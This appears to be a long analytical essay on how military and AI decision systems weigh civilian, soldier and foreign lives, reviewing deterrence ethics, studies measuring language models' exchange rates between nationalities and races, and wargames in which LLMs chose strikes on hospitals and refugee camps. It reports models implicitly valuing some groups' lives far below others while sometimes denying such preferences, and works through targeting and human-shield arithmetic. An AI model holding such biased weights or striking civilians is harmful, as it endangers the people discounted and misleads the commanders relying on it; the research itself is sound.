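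A rule about intentions is sometimes less strict than equal weighting. It may allow a strike on a missile base that kills a million people as a side effect, if the military gain is large enough. Equal weighting would forbid the strike unless it saved more than a million lives. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny (1985) accepts that some uses of nuclear weapons, such as shooting down missiles or attacking submarines, could be legitimate in themselves, although his earlier work condemns even a conditional intention to massacre civilians.

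In reply to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, Kavka discusses two imaginary defences that can each turn back half of the missiles in an attack. One can only return them to where they came from, which might be near a city. The other sends them to targets chosen in advance, and its owner has chosen cities to deter the enemy. Suppose both would prevent the same attacks and would kill the same number of civilians if they failed to prevent one. An analyst who only counts deaths would see no difference between them. Dworkin would allow the first and forbid the second, because the second's owner uses the danger to civilians as a means of preventing an attack.

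Kavka agrees that the two owners may have different values but thinks both may be acting permissibly. He compares them to someone who throws a stick of dynamite out of a window to escape serious injury, although it could hurt a passer-by. The comparison is less convincing for the owner who chose the cities, because the threat against them works only because people live there, while the person with the dynamite gains nothing from the passer-by being there.

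Another objection to deterrence is that it is unfair to people in countries without nuclear weapons. Dworkin points out in *Nuclear Intentions* that those harmed by fallout there would be noncombatants on even the broadest definition. Lackey calculated in 1985 that the states practising deterrence had only a third of the world's population. The other two thirds faced some of the danger without having chosen it, and could not impose a similar risk in return. Equal weighting counts their deaths in full, which the nuclear exchange models did not, but it doesn't account for their lack of consent. Dworkin thinks a country that makes nuclear threats must be able to show the people it endangers that they benefit on the whole. Kavka replies that this requirement would also rule out quarantines, and private cars in a world where some people don't drive. Lackey compares the risk of deterrence with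 that of driving. If a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, and American drivers kill 20,000 people a year, then deterrence is more dangerous to those foreigners than driving is to Americans when it causes such a catastrophe more than once in 10,000 years.

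## Weights on lives measured in language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text, and developers then train them to give helpful answers. When someone asks a model which of two groups of people to save, it usually picks one, even though nobody gave it a table of how much a life in each country should count. Researchers can infer the weights it places on different lives from many such choices, much as Carlson inferred weights from the Air Force's rules on when a pilot should eject.

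### From forced choices to an exchange rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed the method that later studies adapt. They show a model two outcomes and ask which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. The outcomes range from saving a child to receiving a kayak. They usually ask each question ten times. They also swap the two options, because a model that is unsure may always answer with the same letter. They then average the answers to get the probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

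They then look for a set of scores that explains all these probabilities together. Each outcome gets an average score, its *utility* *μ*, and a variance *σ*², which allows for answers that change from one attempt to the next. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It turns a value of zero into 50 per cent and a value of 1 into 84 per cent.

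The last step compares groups of people. For each group, the researchers fit a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people, *N*:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

The slope *a* measures how strongly the model responds to the number of people saved, and *b* is the utility of saving one person. The exchange rate is the number of people in one group who must be saved to equal the utility of saving one person in the other.

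Suppose the curve for an invented country P is 0.5 ln *N* + 1, and the curve for country Q is 0.5 ln *N* + 2.15. Saving one person from Q has a utility of 2.15. Saving *N* people from P is equally good when

0.5 ln *N* + 1 = 2.15, so ln *N* = 2.3, so *N* ≈ 10.

The exchange rate is therefore ten people from P for one from Q. If the two variances add up to 1, the model would choose as follows.

| People saved from P | Chance that the model saves one person from Q instead |
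|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 13% |

Halving both slopes from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the exchange rate from 10 to 100, even though the model would still save the person from Q 87 per cent of the time when the numbers were equal. A model can therefore have a very large exchange rate because its choices depend little on the number of people saved.

The rate can also depend on how many people are at stake. If Q's slope fell to 0.4 and nothing else changed, one person from Q would still equal ten from P, but 100 people from Q would equal about 400 from P, a rate of about four to one. When the slopes differ, a single published figure doesn't show this variation.

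With these curves and variances, a model chooses 100 people over ten as reliably as it chooses ten over one. This resembles Slovic's psychic numbing, but the curve describes how reliably a model chooses, so it isn't direct evidence that the hundredth person counts for less than the first.

### What GPT-4o's choices implied

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ranked lives in the United States significantly below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. Hausken assumed the same ratio in his illustration of the Iraq War, but with American lives counting for more. When asked outright, GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

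These choices were largely consistent. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, in which a model chooses the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, relabelled the options or put unrelated software code before the questions.

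All the models in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are poor evidence about current models. The blogger Arctotherium repeated the exercise on models from late 2025, and the forum post *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* quotes the results. The new results compare people by race, sex, religion and immigration status instead of by country. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person from terminal illness at one eighth of saving a Black person. OpenAI's GPT-5 valued white people at one twentieth of other racial groups, which it valued almost equally. xAI's Grok 4 Fast came close to valuing people equally across both race and sex.

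A far more extreme figure from Arctotherium puts Claude Haiku 4.5's exchange rate at roughly 7,000 American immigration officers to one undocumented immigrant. The slope could explain much of its size. If a model picks one group 98.6 per cent of the time when the numbers are equal, the utility gap is about 2.2 with the variances used above. The exchange rate is then about 9 if the slope is 1, and about 6,600 if the slope is 0.25. A rate of 7,000 also assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the numbers tested, unless the model was asked about thousands of officers.

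In a closer repeat covering nationality, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models available in 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models chose between outcomes that included saving 1,000 people from a named country from terminal illness. For each model, Zhou and Ackerman fitted a single ranking to some of its choices and used it to predict others. For countries, 89 to 95 per cent of the predictions were right.

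This shows that the choices were orderly, but not that the models favoured some nationalities. Each outcome combined a country with a number of people, so a model that ignored nationality and always saved the larger number would also be easy to predict. Establishing a bias would require comparing the countries' curves at the same numbers of people.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It asks each model which of two countries it trusts more to be a force for good, and which it would rather see gain influence. Exchange rates between lives can't be derived from its rankings, because a model could distrust a country's government and still value its citizens' lives as much as anyone else's.

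### When the task changes

People usually ask a model to help with a task, rather than asking which of two states of the world it prefers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task affects the answers. The study used two Llama models from Meta (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered the same questions with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and could reason briefly before choosing.

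In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which is more democratic and which has "better vibes". For the larger Llama model, pairs of tasks produced significantly different choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, or 37 per cent. Rewording the question produced significant differences in only 10 per cent of comparisons, and changing how random the answers were did so in 5 per cent. The tests in *Utility Engineering* mostly varied the wording and format, or added irrelevant text, so they could have missed the effect of the task.

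The second experiment comes closer to weighing lives. It used 50 outcomes, 14 of which involved either averting one death or adding one year of life in one of seven world regions. The others involved money, animals, world events and the interests of AI systems. For every task, each model chose between every pair of outcomes ten times in each order, for a total of 122,500 choices.

The models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, where 1 means an identical order. This mostly reflects that they consistently rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt. On average across the models, 61 per cent of outcomes still changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

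Trhlik and colleagues also divided the utility of one outcome by the utility of another and compared this ratio across the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. This multiple was 1.69 for the smaller Llama model and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the least stable tenth of pairs, the multiple averaged 22 or more.

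The researchers call these ratios exchange rates, but they are calculated differently from the rates in *Utility Engineering*. If averting a death has a utility of 3 in one region and 2 in another, with "no change" set at zero, the ratio is 1.5. That paper's method, with a slope of 0.5, would turn the same gap of 1 into a rate of about 7.4 people to one. The figure of 2.47 also covers every kind of outcome, including cats and nuclear war, and a ratio can vary widely when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. When the researchers compared lives and life-years with receiving $1 million or $100 million, the largest ratio was about 1.9 times the smallest.

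A change of that size could still alter a recommendation. In the invented choice between a strike and a raid, the break-even weight on a foreign civilian is 0.08. A model that applied a weight of 0.05 in one task and 0.12 in another would recommend the strike in the first and the raid in the second, although the weights differ by a factor of only 2.4. Larger biases would be less likely to switch which group they favour. If a rate of ten people to one varied by a factor of 2.47, it might range from about 6 to 16, but it would still favour the same group.

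An exchange rate measured this way therefore depends on both the model and its task, and no single task gives the model's true rate. Leaving the task out doesn't produce a neutral figure. The answers given with no stated task differed from the others more than any except the Reddit ones did. In the country comparisons, all five models favoured rich countries more than their own average when they had no task, and favoured poorer countries more than their average when they wrote a video blog script.

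At least in some models, the ranking of lives may be more stable than the size of the gaps between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task overall, but the correlation between its rankings of the 14 human-life outcomes never fell below 0.96. For Qwen3-30B, it fell as low as 0.42. Claude's result is modest evidence of a stable regional order, because a model that always ranked averted deaths above extra life-years would have a fairly high correlation even if its ranking of regions was inconsistent.

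### Civilian harm in simulated crises

Saving people from illness is also very different from choosing targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in charge of simulated air conflicts. All three companies had American defence contracts, and the Pentagon was already developing systems that use language models to draft operational plans. One of them, Thunderforge, is meant to propose courses of action and test them in automated wargames.

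In each simulation, one model controlled all six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose three of 30 actions, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. The scenario was the same except for its location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Drinkall ran it ten times for each model in each region, for a total of 90 simulations.

Drinkall gave each strike on a civilian or dual-use target (one that serves both soldiers and civilians) a score for expected civilian casualties, an idea taken from the casualty cut-off. The scores, averaged from three past attacks on each type of target, were 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 86 for a refugee camp and 210 for a hospital. Strikes on purely military targets had no score, so any harm to civilians living near an airbase was left out.

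| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target in about 1.4 per cent of the 252 actions (six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns). Even that rate is alarming, because the law forbids deliberately attacking a hospital or refugee camp whatever the military gain. Llama's strikes on civilian and dual-use targets scored 28.4 on average, compared with 17.6 for Gemini's. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

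Drinkall found little evidence of regional bias. The likelihood of striking a civilian target did not differ significantly between regions. Gemini hit dual-use targets 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and Llama hit them about 1.5 times as often in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea, but most other regional comparisons showed no significant difference. Drinkall ran ten simulations per model in each region, a sample that can easily miss a moderate bias. Drinkall also left the countries unnamed to stop the models from imitating real governments, so the test shows little about how a model would treat people identified as Iranian or Polish.

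The scores can't be turned into weights on civilian lives either, because the simulation, like Statman and colleagues' survey of academics and officers, doesn't specify how many lives a strike would save. Drinkall notes that half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and that the simulation included no comparison with human planners. The rise over time could come from the models retaliating against one another. Even so, the rise is a reason to doubt that a model's answer to one isolated question predicts what it will recommend after a long crisis.

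### Values, artefacts or guesses

Mazeika and colleagues think the orderly choices show that models have acquired values of their own. They also asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models chose the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the preferences extend beyond choices between A and B, although it leaves many answers unexplained.

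The forced choice may also create the preference. Someone who thinks two lives matter equally can't say so if the only answers are A and B. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to answer A when it had no clear preference, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders of the options turns these answers into a 50 per cent preference for each outcome, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

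That deals with a habit of choosing one letter, but not with a slight bias towards one nationality that a model uses only to break ties. Such a bias would have a limited effect, though, because one extra American would be enough to change the model's choice. The exchange rate would come out close to 1 as long as the researchers tested similar numbers. A rate of ten to one means that the model often saves fewer people because of where they come from. That could be an artefact only if the format also made the model neglect the numbers.

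A model's answers may instead reflect assumptions about facts that the question leaves out, such as that a Nigerian with a terminal illness is younger than an American with one, or less likely to get treatment without help. If saving the Nigerian added 40 years of life and saving the American added 10, someone who valued every year equally would consider saving one Nigerian as good as saving four Americans. Age alone is unlikely to explain the rate of roughly 20 to one that *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* attributes to GPT-4o for these two nationalities. The answers might also reflect predictions of what the questioner wants to hear, or of what a typical Reddit user would write. Trhlik and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate a change in preferences from a change in such assumptions or predictions.

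If a model favours a region only because of an assumption that patients there are younger, the preference should appear when the choice is about averting a death but not when it is about adding one year of life. The researchers have published more than 1.2 million choices from their two experiments, which others could use to help test this. The table lists the results expected under each explanation for three further tests.

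| Test | Stable values | Artefact of forced choice | Guess about missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the answer "no preference" | Rate persists | Rate moves close to 1 | Rate persists |
| Specify equal ages, years gained and chances of treatment | Rate persists | Rate persists | Rate moves close to 1 |
| Ask for a ranking of real aid projects | Similar rate | Rate disappears | Rate depends on the facts supplied |

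It would also help to measure the same rate in several ways, for example by asking for a choice, a price and a direct statement of how many lives are equal. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports a similar test with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The researchers asked models to judge a person's preferences and checked whether one dollar value for each item could explain the answers to different kinds of question. The answers were not consistent. This is only indirect evidence about lives, because the models were estimating someone else's tastes.

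Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' preferences affect their behaviour. They asked their seven models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese texts. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The outcome was one the model had ranked either high or low. Other models then judged the work without being told which outcome was at stake.

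Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the work. The method could detect differences in quality, since telling the models to try harder produced the better work 77 per cent of the time, and working for a harmful cause made their work worse.

This is good evidence that the measured preferences don't motivate these models the way a person's strongest wishes might. It is less reassuring about software that ranks options, because a model doesn't need to try harder to give biased advice. Similarly, a human adviser could write equally well for two charities and still recommend one of them. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or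 no effects on task performance.

The results so far fit none of the three explanations completely. The choices are too orderly to be noise, and GPT-4o's rates are too large for simple tie-breaking. But the rates change with the task, which is evidence against treating any one of them as a fixed value, and tests like those in the table are needed to show how much of the rest comes from guesses. A state's right to rescue its own citizens first doesn't determine whom it may bomb, and for the same reason, rates measured by asking whom to save don't show whom a model would accept killing.

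Developers can change these preferences through training, whatever their cause. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised the share of its choices that agreed with the majority from 73 to 91 per cent. Another language model played the citizens, six for each question, using profiles from US census data. A developer who set the weights on foreign lives this way would be consulting simulated Americans and nobody from the countries concerned.

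## Designing a decision system that weighs lives

A decision-support system is software that ranks or recommends options for a person to approve or reject. Its designers may never enter a value for a foreign civilian's life, but they make other choices that have the same effect.

### Where the weights are

The first thing to examine is the system's objective, which is what it tries to maximise. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes the former US official Steven Feldstein, who thinks militaries use current targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. A system that scores only the number and value of targets gives everyone living near them a weight of zero. A ceiling on civilian deaths, like the casualty cut-offs of earlier American wars, changes this only for strikes that exceed it.

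The scores given to targets matter as much as the penalty for killing civilians. Suppose a system gives a headquarters 80 points and a mortar team 20, and subtracts 2 points for each expected civilian death. It will allow up to 40 expected deaths to destroy the headquarters and 10 to destroy the mortar team. If an analyst raises every target's score by half, those limits rise to 60 and 15, even though the penalty is still 2 points per death.

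Weights also sit in the costs given to errors. Suppose software estimates the chance *q* that a person is a fighter. Let *m* be the cost of killing a civilian by mistake and *f* the cost of letting a fighter go. Striking has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *q*)*m* < *qf*, so *q* > *m* ÷ (*m* + *f*).

A rule to strike only when *q*, the probability that the target is a fighter, is above 90 per cent treats a mistaken killing as nine times as bad as a missed fighter. A 50 per cent threshold treats the two errors as equally bad, so programmers who minimise the number of errors are in effect choosing it. If one escaped fighter in twenty goes on to kill a soldier, and nothing else matters, the 90 per cent rule values a civilian's life at 0.45 of a soldier's, and the 50 per cent rule values it at 0.05.

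A model trained on officers' past decisions will tend to reproduce the weights those decisions gave to different lives, including any that the officers would now reject. If the designers add a language model, the system will also include whatever exchange rates between lives that model learned in training, and those rates can change with the task.

A decision system gives zero weight to people missing from its data, however its formula weighs everyone else. This apparently happened to the children in the Minab school. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, quoted in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), blamed the people who failed to update a database and the people who built a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal".

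A decision system can also leave out options. An article in War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees.

### Adding a third option

Besides a strike or a raid, the army could wait. Suppose that leaving the headquarters alone creates a 20 per cent chance of an attack that kills 30 of the army's own civilians, each with a weight of 1. The expected weighted deaths are then 6 for waiting, and still 60*w* for the strike and 4 + 10*w* for the raid.

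| Weight on a foreign civilian | Strike | Raid | Waiting | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | Strike |
| 0.08 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6 | Strike or raid |
| 0.15 | 9 | 5.5 | 6 | Raid |
| 0.2 | 12 | 6 | 6 | Raid or waiting |
| 1 | 60 | 14 | 6 | Waiting |

The strike scores best when *w* is below 0.08, the raid between 0.08 and 0.2, and waiting above 0.2. If the software doesn't list waiting as an option, a commander who counts everyone equally will order the raid, with 14 expected deaths, instead of waiting, with 6.

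An auditor can run the calculation backwards. A system that recommends the raid here is acting as if *w* were between 0.08 and 0.2, if it cares only about these deaths and accepts these forecasts. To narrow the range, the auditor can take waiting off the list and change the number of civilians the strike would kill, *N*, until the recommendation switches. At that point *Nw* = 4 + 10*w*, so

*w* = 4 ÷ (*N* − 10).

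A system that switches at 14 civilians weights everyone equally. One that switches at 30 has an implied weight of 0.2, and one that switches at 90 has an implied weight of 0.05. The auditor can infer these weights without seeing inside the software, even if the system has no stated weights. Repeating the test with only the civilians' nationality changed would show whether the system favours some foreigners over others. If the switch point varies when the auditor rewords the case, the system has no stable weight, and a commander should know that before relying on it.

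The auditor also has to check the forecasts. If *p* is the chance of an attack, the raid beats waiting when 4 + 10*w* < 30*p*, or *w* < 3*p* − 0.4. Doubling *p* from 20 to 40 per cent raises the break-even weight from 0.2 to 0.8, so an analyst who wants a raid can get one by exaggerating the threat, without changing the weights. If *p* is only 10 per cent, the raid is never the best option. The strike is best at weights below 0.05, and waiting is best at weights above that.

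With equal weights, waiting is better than the raid unless the chance of an attack is above 47 per cent. If the raid would also kill 8 enemy fighters and their lives count equally, that threshold rises to 73 per cent. The strike is worse than waiting even if the attack is certain, because it kills 60 people to save 30.

### Three designs

The simplest design is a weighted sum, which multiplies each expected death by its weight, adds up the results and selects the option with the lowest total. It can use any exchange rate and apply it consistently to thousands of cases. It can also give more weight to killing people than to failing to save them. If every life counts equally but the designer doubles the weight on civilians whom the army itself kills, the raid's total is 24, and waiting has a lower total until the chance of an attack passes 80 per cent.

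A weighted sum can't represent an absolute ban, such as one on bombing hospitals, because a large enough benefit could outweigh any finite penalty. It also counts a one in five chance of 30 deaths the same as 6 certain deaths, and doesn't account for how much danger any one soldier faces.

Some consequences are hard to fit into a system that weighs lives. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical lawful strike that would probably wreck secret ceasefire talks in which the target is taking part. A designer could count the lives a ceasefire might save, but the figure would be little more than a guess. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser answers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser answers whether it should.

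Another design first discards every option that breaks a hard limit, such as a ban on attacking hospitals or on killing more than 20 civilians, and then ranks the rest by the weighted sum. This suits rules that should hold whatever the advantage. But the limits can hide the weights used in the ranking. In the three-option case, a ceiling of 20 removes the strike, and a system that gives foreign civilians no weight then recommends the raid, because it counts 4 deaths for the raid and 6 for the remaining option. That system looks careful, but if it is given a second raid plan that kills 3 soldiers and 19 civilians instead of 4 and 10, it will choose that plan, accepting nine more civilian deaths to save one soldier. Giving foreign civilians any weight above 0.11 would reverse the choice.

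A ceiling of 20 civilian deaths per strike would reject a plan that kills 21 civilians to save 100 people, but allow one that kills 20 to save a single soldier. It also wouldn't limit the total deaths from many strikes. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, asks whether the law has fallen behind if an army can carry out 1,000 strikes in a day, each lawful on its own. If each killed ten civilians, 10,000 would die without any strike exceeding the ceiling. A designer could add a ceiling for the whole campaign, but whether a strike was approved would then depend partly on how many people earlier strikes had killed.

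The last design lists the deaths in each group but gives no total. It leaves the comparison to the commander, much as Hitch and McKean wanted analysts to do in 1960.

| Option | Own soldiers killed | Own civilians killed | Foreign civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Raid | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Waiting | 0 | 20% chance of 30 | 0 |

Software can safely remove an option from such a list only if another option is at least as good for every group and better for at least one, which rules out none of the options here. The display distinguishes a certain loss from a gamble, and the commander can consider ceasefire talks or a soldier's fair share of danger without assigning them numbers.

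The commander's choice still implies a weight, which may differ from yesterday's or from the next officer's. Comparing three columns also takes time, so a hurried commander may just take whatever is at the top. It would help if the screen also showed the break-even weights. Here, the strike is best if a foreign civilian counts for less than 0.08 of a soldier, the raid is best between 0.08 and 0.2, and waiting is best above that. A commander who orders the strike would then have to accept on the record that a foreign civilian counts for less than a twelfth of a soldier, or explain what else decided it.

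### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used US Army funding to build a prototype of the design with hard limits. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Arkin's governor sits between the software that controls an armed drone and the drone's weapons, and can block an attack.

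The governor first checks that the drone has identified its target with enough certainty. It then compares the attack with a list of prohibitions. Prohibitions from the law of war are stored in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. Those from the rules of engagement apply to one mission. If the attack breaks any prohibition, the governor blocks it. If it breaks none, the governor checks that the orders require an attack.

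It weighs the harm only after that. It searches weapons and release positions for the combination that causes the least "carnage", an estimate that covers damaged buildings as well as civilian, enemy and friendly casualties. Finally, it compares the expected damage with the importance of the target, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Importance of the target | Highest collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
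| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery, which it classed as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the convoy's importance rating of 2 permitted low collateral damage.

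Arkin chose the levels purely for illustration, but they show how a verbal label can conceal a weight on lives. Whoever decides how many deaths count as "low" is also deciding how much the people in the taxi matter, and raising the convoy from 2 to 3 makes them matter less. The certainty the drone needs is also a weight, as is the way the estimate of carnage combines a dead civilian with a dead soldier or a ruined house.

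The governor also can't block an attack on a hospital that it has misclassified as a barracks. Arkin and colleagues assumed that machines would eventually tell targets apart well enough.

Arkin also argued that a robot has no need to defend itself, so designers can have it put civilians' lives ahead of its own survival. This argument doesn't depend on the governor. If machines replaced the four soldiers who die in the raid, the raid's weighted loss would be 10*w*, and the raid would be better than the strike at any positive weight. That would remove most of the disagreement about soldiers and foreign civilians from this case. Waiting would still be better than the raid at weights above 0.6, because the raid would still kill ten people.

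Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback". He did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the governor.

### In the Moment

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has taken quite a different approach in its In the Moment programme. The programme deals with triage, the decision about which wounded people to treat first. DARPA (2022) planned 24 months of work on small units and another 18 on mass-casualty events. Turek (2024) describes the aim in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* as aligning algorithms with the key attributes of trusted humans. The hypothesis, according to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), is that where experts disagree, people will be more willing to hand difficult decisions to software that decides as they would.

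*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's evaluation team, lists four attributes. "Merit focus" is how much someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened, and "affiliation focus" is how much someone favours patients close to their own unit. The other two are how much a medic protects their own safety, and whether a medic looks for more casualties or stays with current patients.

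Affiliation focus gives lives different weights. Suppose a medic can either raise the survival chance of a soldier from their own unit by 20 percentage points or raise a foreign soldier's by 50. A medic who treats their comrade first is giving the foreign soldier's life at most 0.4 times the weight of the comrade's. Software with a high affiliation focus would make the same choice. That might break the law, because the First Geneva Convention allows some wounded soldiers to be treated before others only for urgent medical reasons.

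Language models respond to such settings. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) tested models aligned to high or low levels of attributes such as fairness and moral desert. *ALIGN* (2025) uses six of these attributes and gives the example of an injured thief and a less badly injured person who had tried to stop the thief. The unadjusted model chose to treat the thief first. With moral desert set high, it chose the other person, citing greater "moral merit". The setting can be just a passage of text. *DecisionFlow* (2025) includes a military triage prompt with a space for an explanation of each "target bias", and the model must reason from that ethical stance.

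McVay and colleagues analysed results from 64 military medics. Each medic's attributes were measured, and the medic then saw decisions made by software that was closely matched to those attributes, badly matched or not adjusted at all. Medics trusted the software more when its decisions were like their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match explained about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When medics had to delegate decisions to one system, they chose the matched one over the unadjusted one 85 per cent of the time.

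That is decent evidence that shared weights make people willing to delegate, but it doesn't show that the weights are good. A medic who wrongly neglects foreigners will presumably trust software that neglects them too. For triage, matching one expert may be acceptable where several answers are reasonable. Matching one officer would be much worse for air strikes, because how much the people in a street counted would depend on who was on duty. The evaluation team suggests extending the work to cyber defence and medical back-up, not to targeting. The visible setting is still worth copying, since an inspector can read it and ask who chose it.

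### Who may set the weights

Under In the Moment's approach, the user's values set the weights, while Arkin's governor fixes the legal limits centrally. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, gives control to the chain of command. It requires military AI to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable such a system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

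The memorandum followed a dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of the Pentagon's main targeting software. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not want Claude used for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

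The government has good reason to object to secret changes. A commander who thinks a ranking uses a weight of 0.2 will misread it if a programmer has secretly changed the figure to 1, and the programmer wasn't elected to make that decision. That objection doesn't apply to a company that openly refuses to build a system with a weight of zero.

The memorandum also forbids embedding "ideological bias" in military AI. That rule can't determine which weight to use, because a weight of 0.1 reflects a moral view just as much as a weight of 1 does.

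Legislators could set a permitted range for the weight given to foreign lives and require commanders to record why they chose a figure within it. That would at least leave the choice to people who are accountable for it. But foreigners at risk from an airstrike can't vote for those legislators, so the range should have a minimum that neither a commander nor a majority at home can lower.

### Opponents who know the weight

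If an enemy knows how much weight a system gives to civilians, the enemy can calculate how many human shields it needs. Suppose the raid is impossible and the army must either strike the headquarters or wait, and waiting counts as a loss of 6. If there are *N* civilians in the building and each has weight *w*, the strike counts as a loss of *Nw*, so waiting is better once *N* exceeds 6 ÷ *w*. With equal weights, any number above 6 protects the building. At a weight of 0.2 the enemy needs more than 30, and at 0.05 more than 120.

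A lower weight therefore makes shields less effective, but the enemy still has a reason to use them. An enemy able to round up 121 people might do so, endangering far more civilians than it would need against an army that counted everyone equally. Better alternatives weaken the incentive more reliably. If machines could carry out a raid that killed two civilians no matter how many people were in the building, extra shields would gain the enemy nothing.

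The army could instead announce that it gives human shields a weight of only 0.05, whatever weight it gives other civilians. Suppose the enemy has ten headquarters with 30 civilians in each. Striking them all kills 300 people and prevents 60 expected deaths, so the policy saves lives on balance only if it discourages the enemy enough to save more than 240 others. That might happen if the enemy only wants to protect its buildings, but it is unlikely if the enemy also gains from pictures of dead civilians. The law also counts against the policy, because Additional Protocol I forbids the use of human shields but does not release the attacker from its duties to the civilians involved.

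The army could keep the weight secret for a while, but an enemy that watches which buildings the army bombs and which it spares can infer the weight with the auditor's calculation. Changing the number often would slow this down. Secrecy would also keep the number from legislators, judges and the soldiers who carry out the strikes, all of whom have less opportunity than the enemy to work it out. The army could publish the groups it counts, the legal limits and the form of the calculation, and show the exact figures to cleared legislators and inspectors. This would give an enemy less to exploit than full publication would, and somebody outside the army could still object.

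### Loyal and impartial systems

A state has serious reasons to want a system that favours its own people. It sends soldiers into danger and owes them protection. Officers may switch off software that they suspect will sacrifice their troops for strangers, and the choices of McVay's medics suggest that people prefer software that matches their priorities. The enemy's system will probably favour the enemy. If only one army's software counts everyone equally, that army's soldiers face extra danger, with no guarantee that its civilians will get the same care in return.

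The case for an impartial system is that the people it may kill have the same claim not to be killed wherever they live. A low weight is also more dangerous in software than in one officer's judgment, because software applies it everywhere, while another officer might refuse a strike that the first would approve. If a slightly lower weight led to one more civilian death in every ten strikes, 10,000 strikes would kill 1,000 more civilians. A shared rule of equal treatment could also spare civilians on both sides. War on the Rocks adds that restraint is in a country's own interest because it helps to hold alliances together and keep voters' consent.

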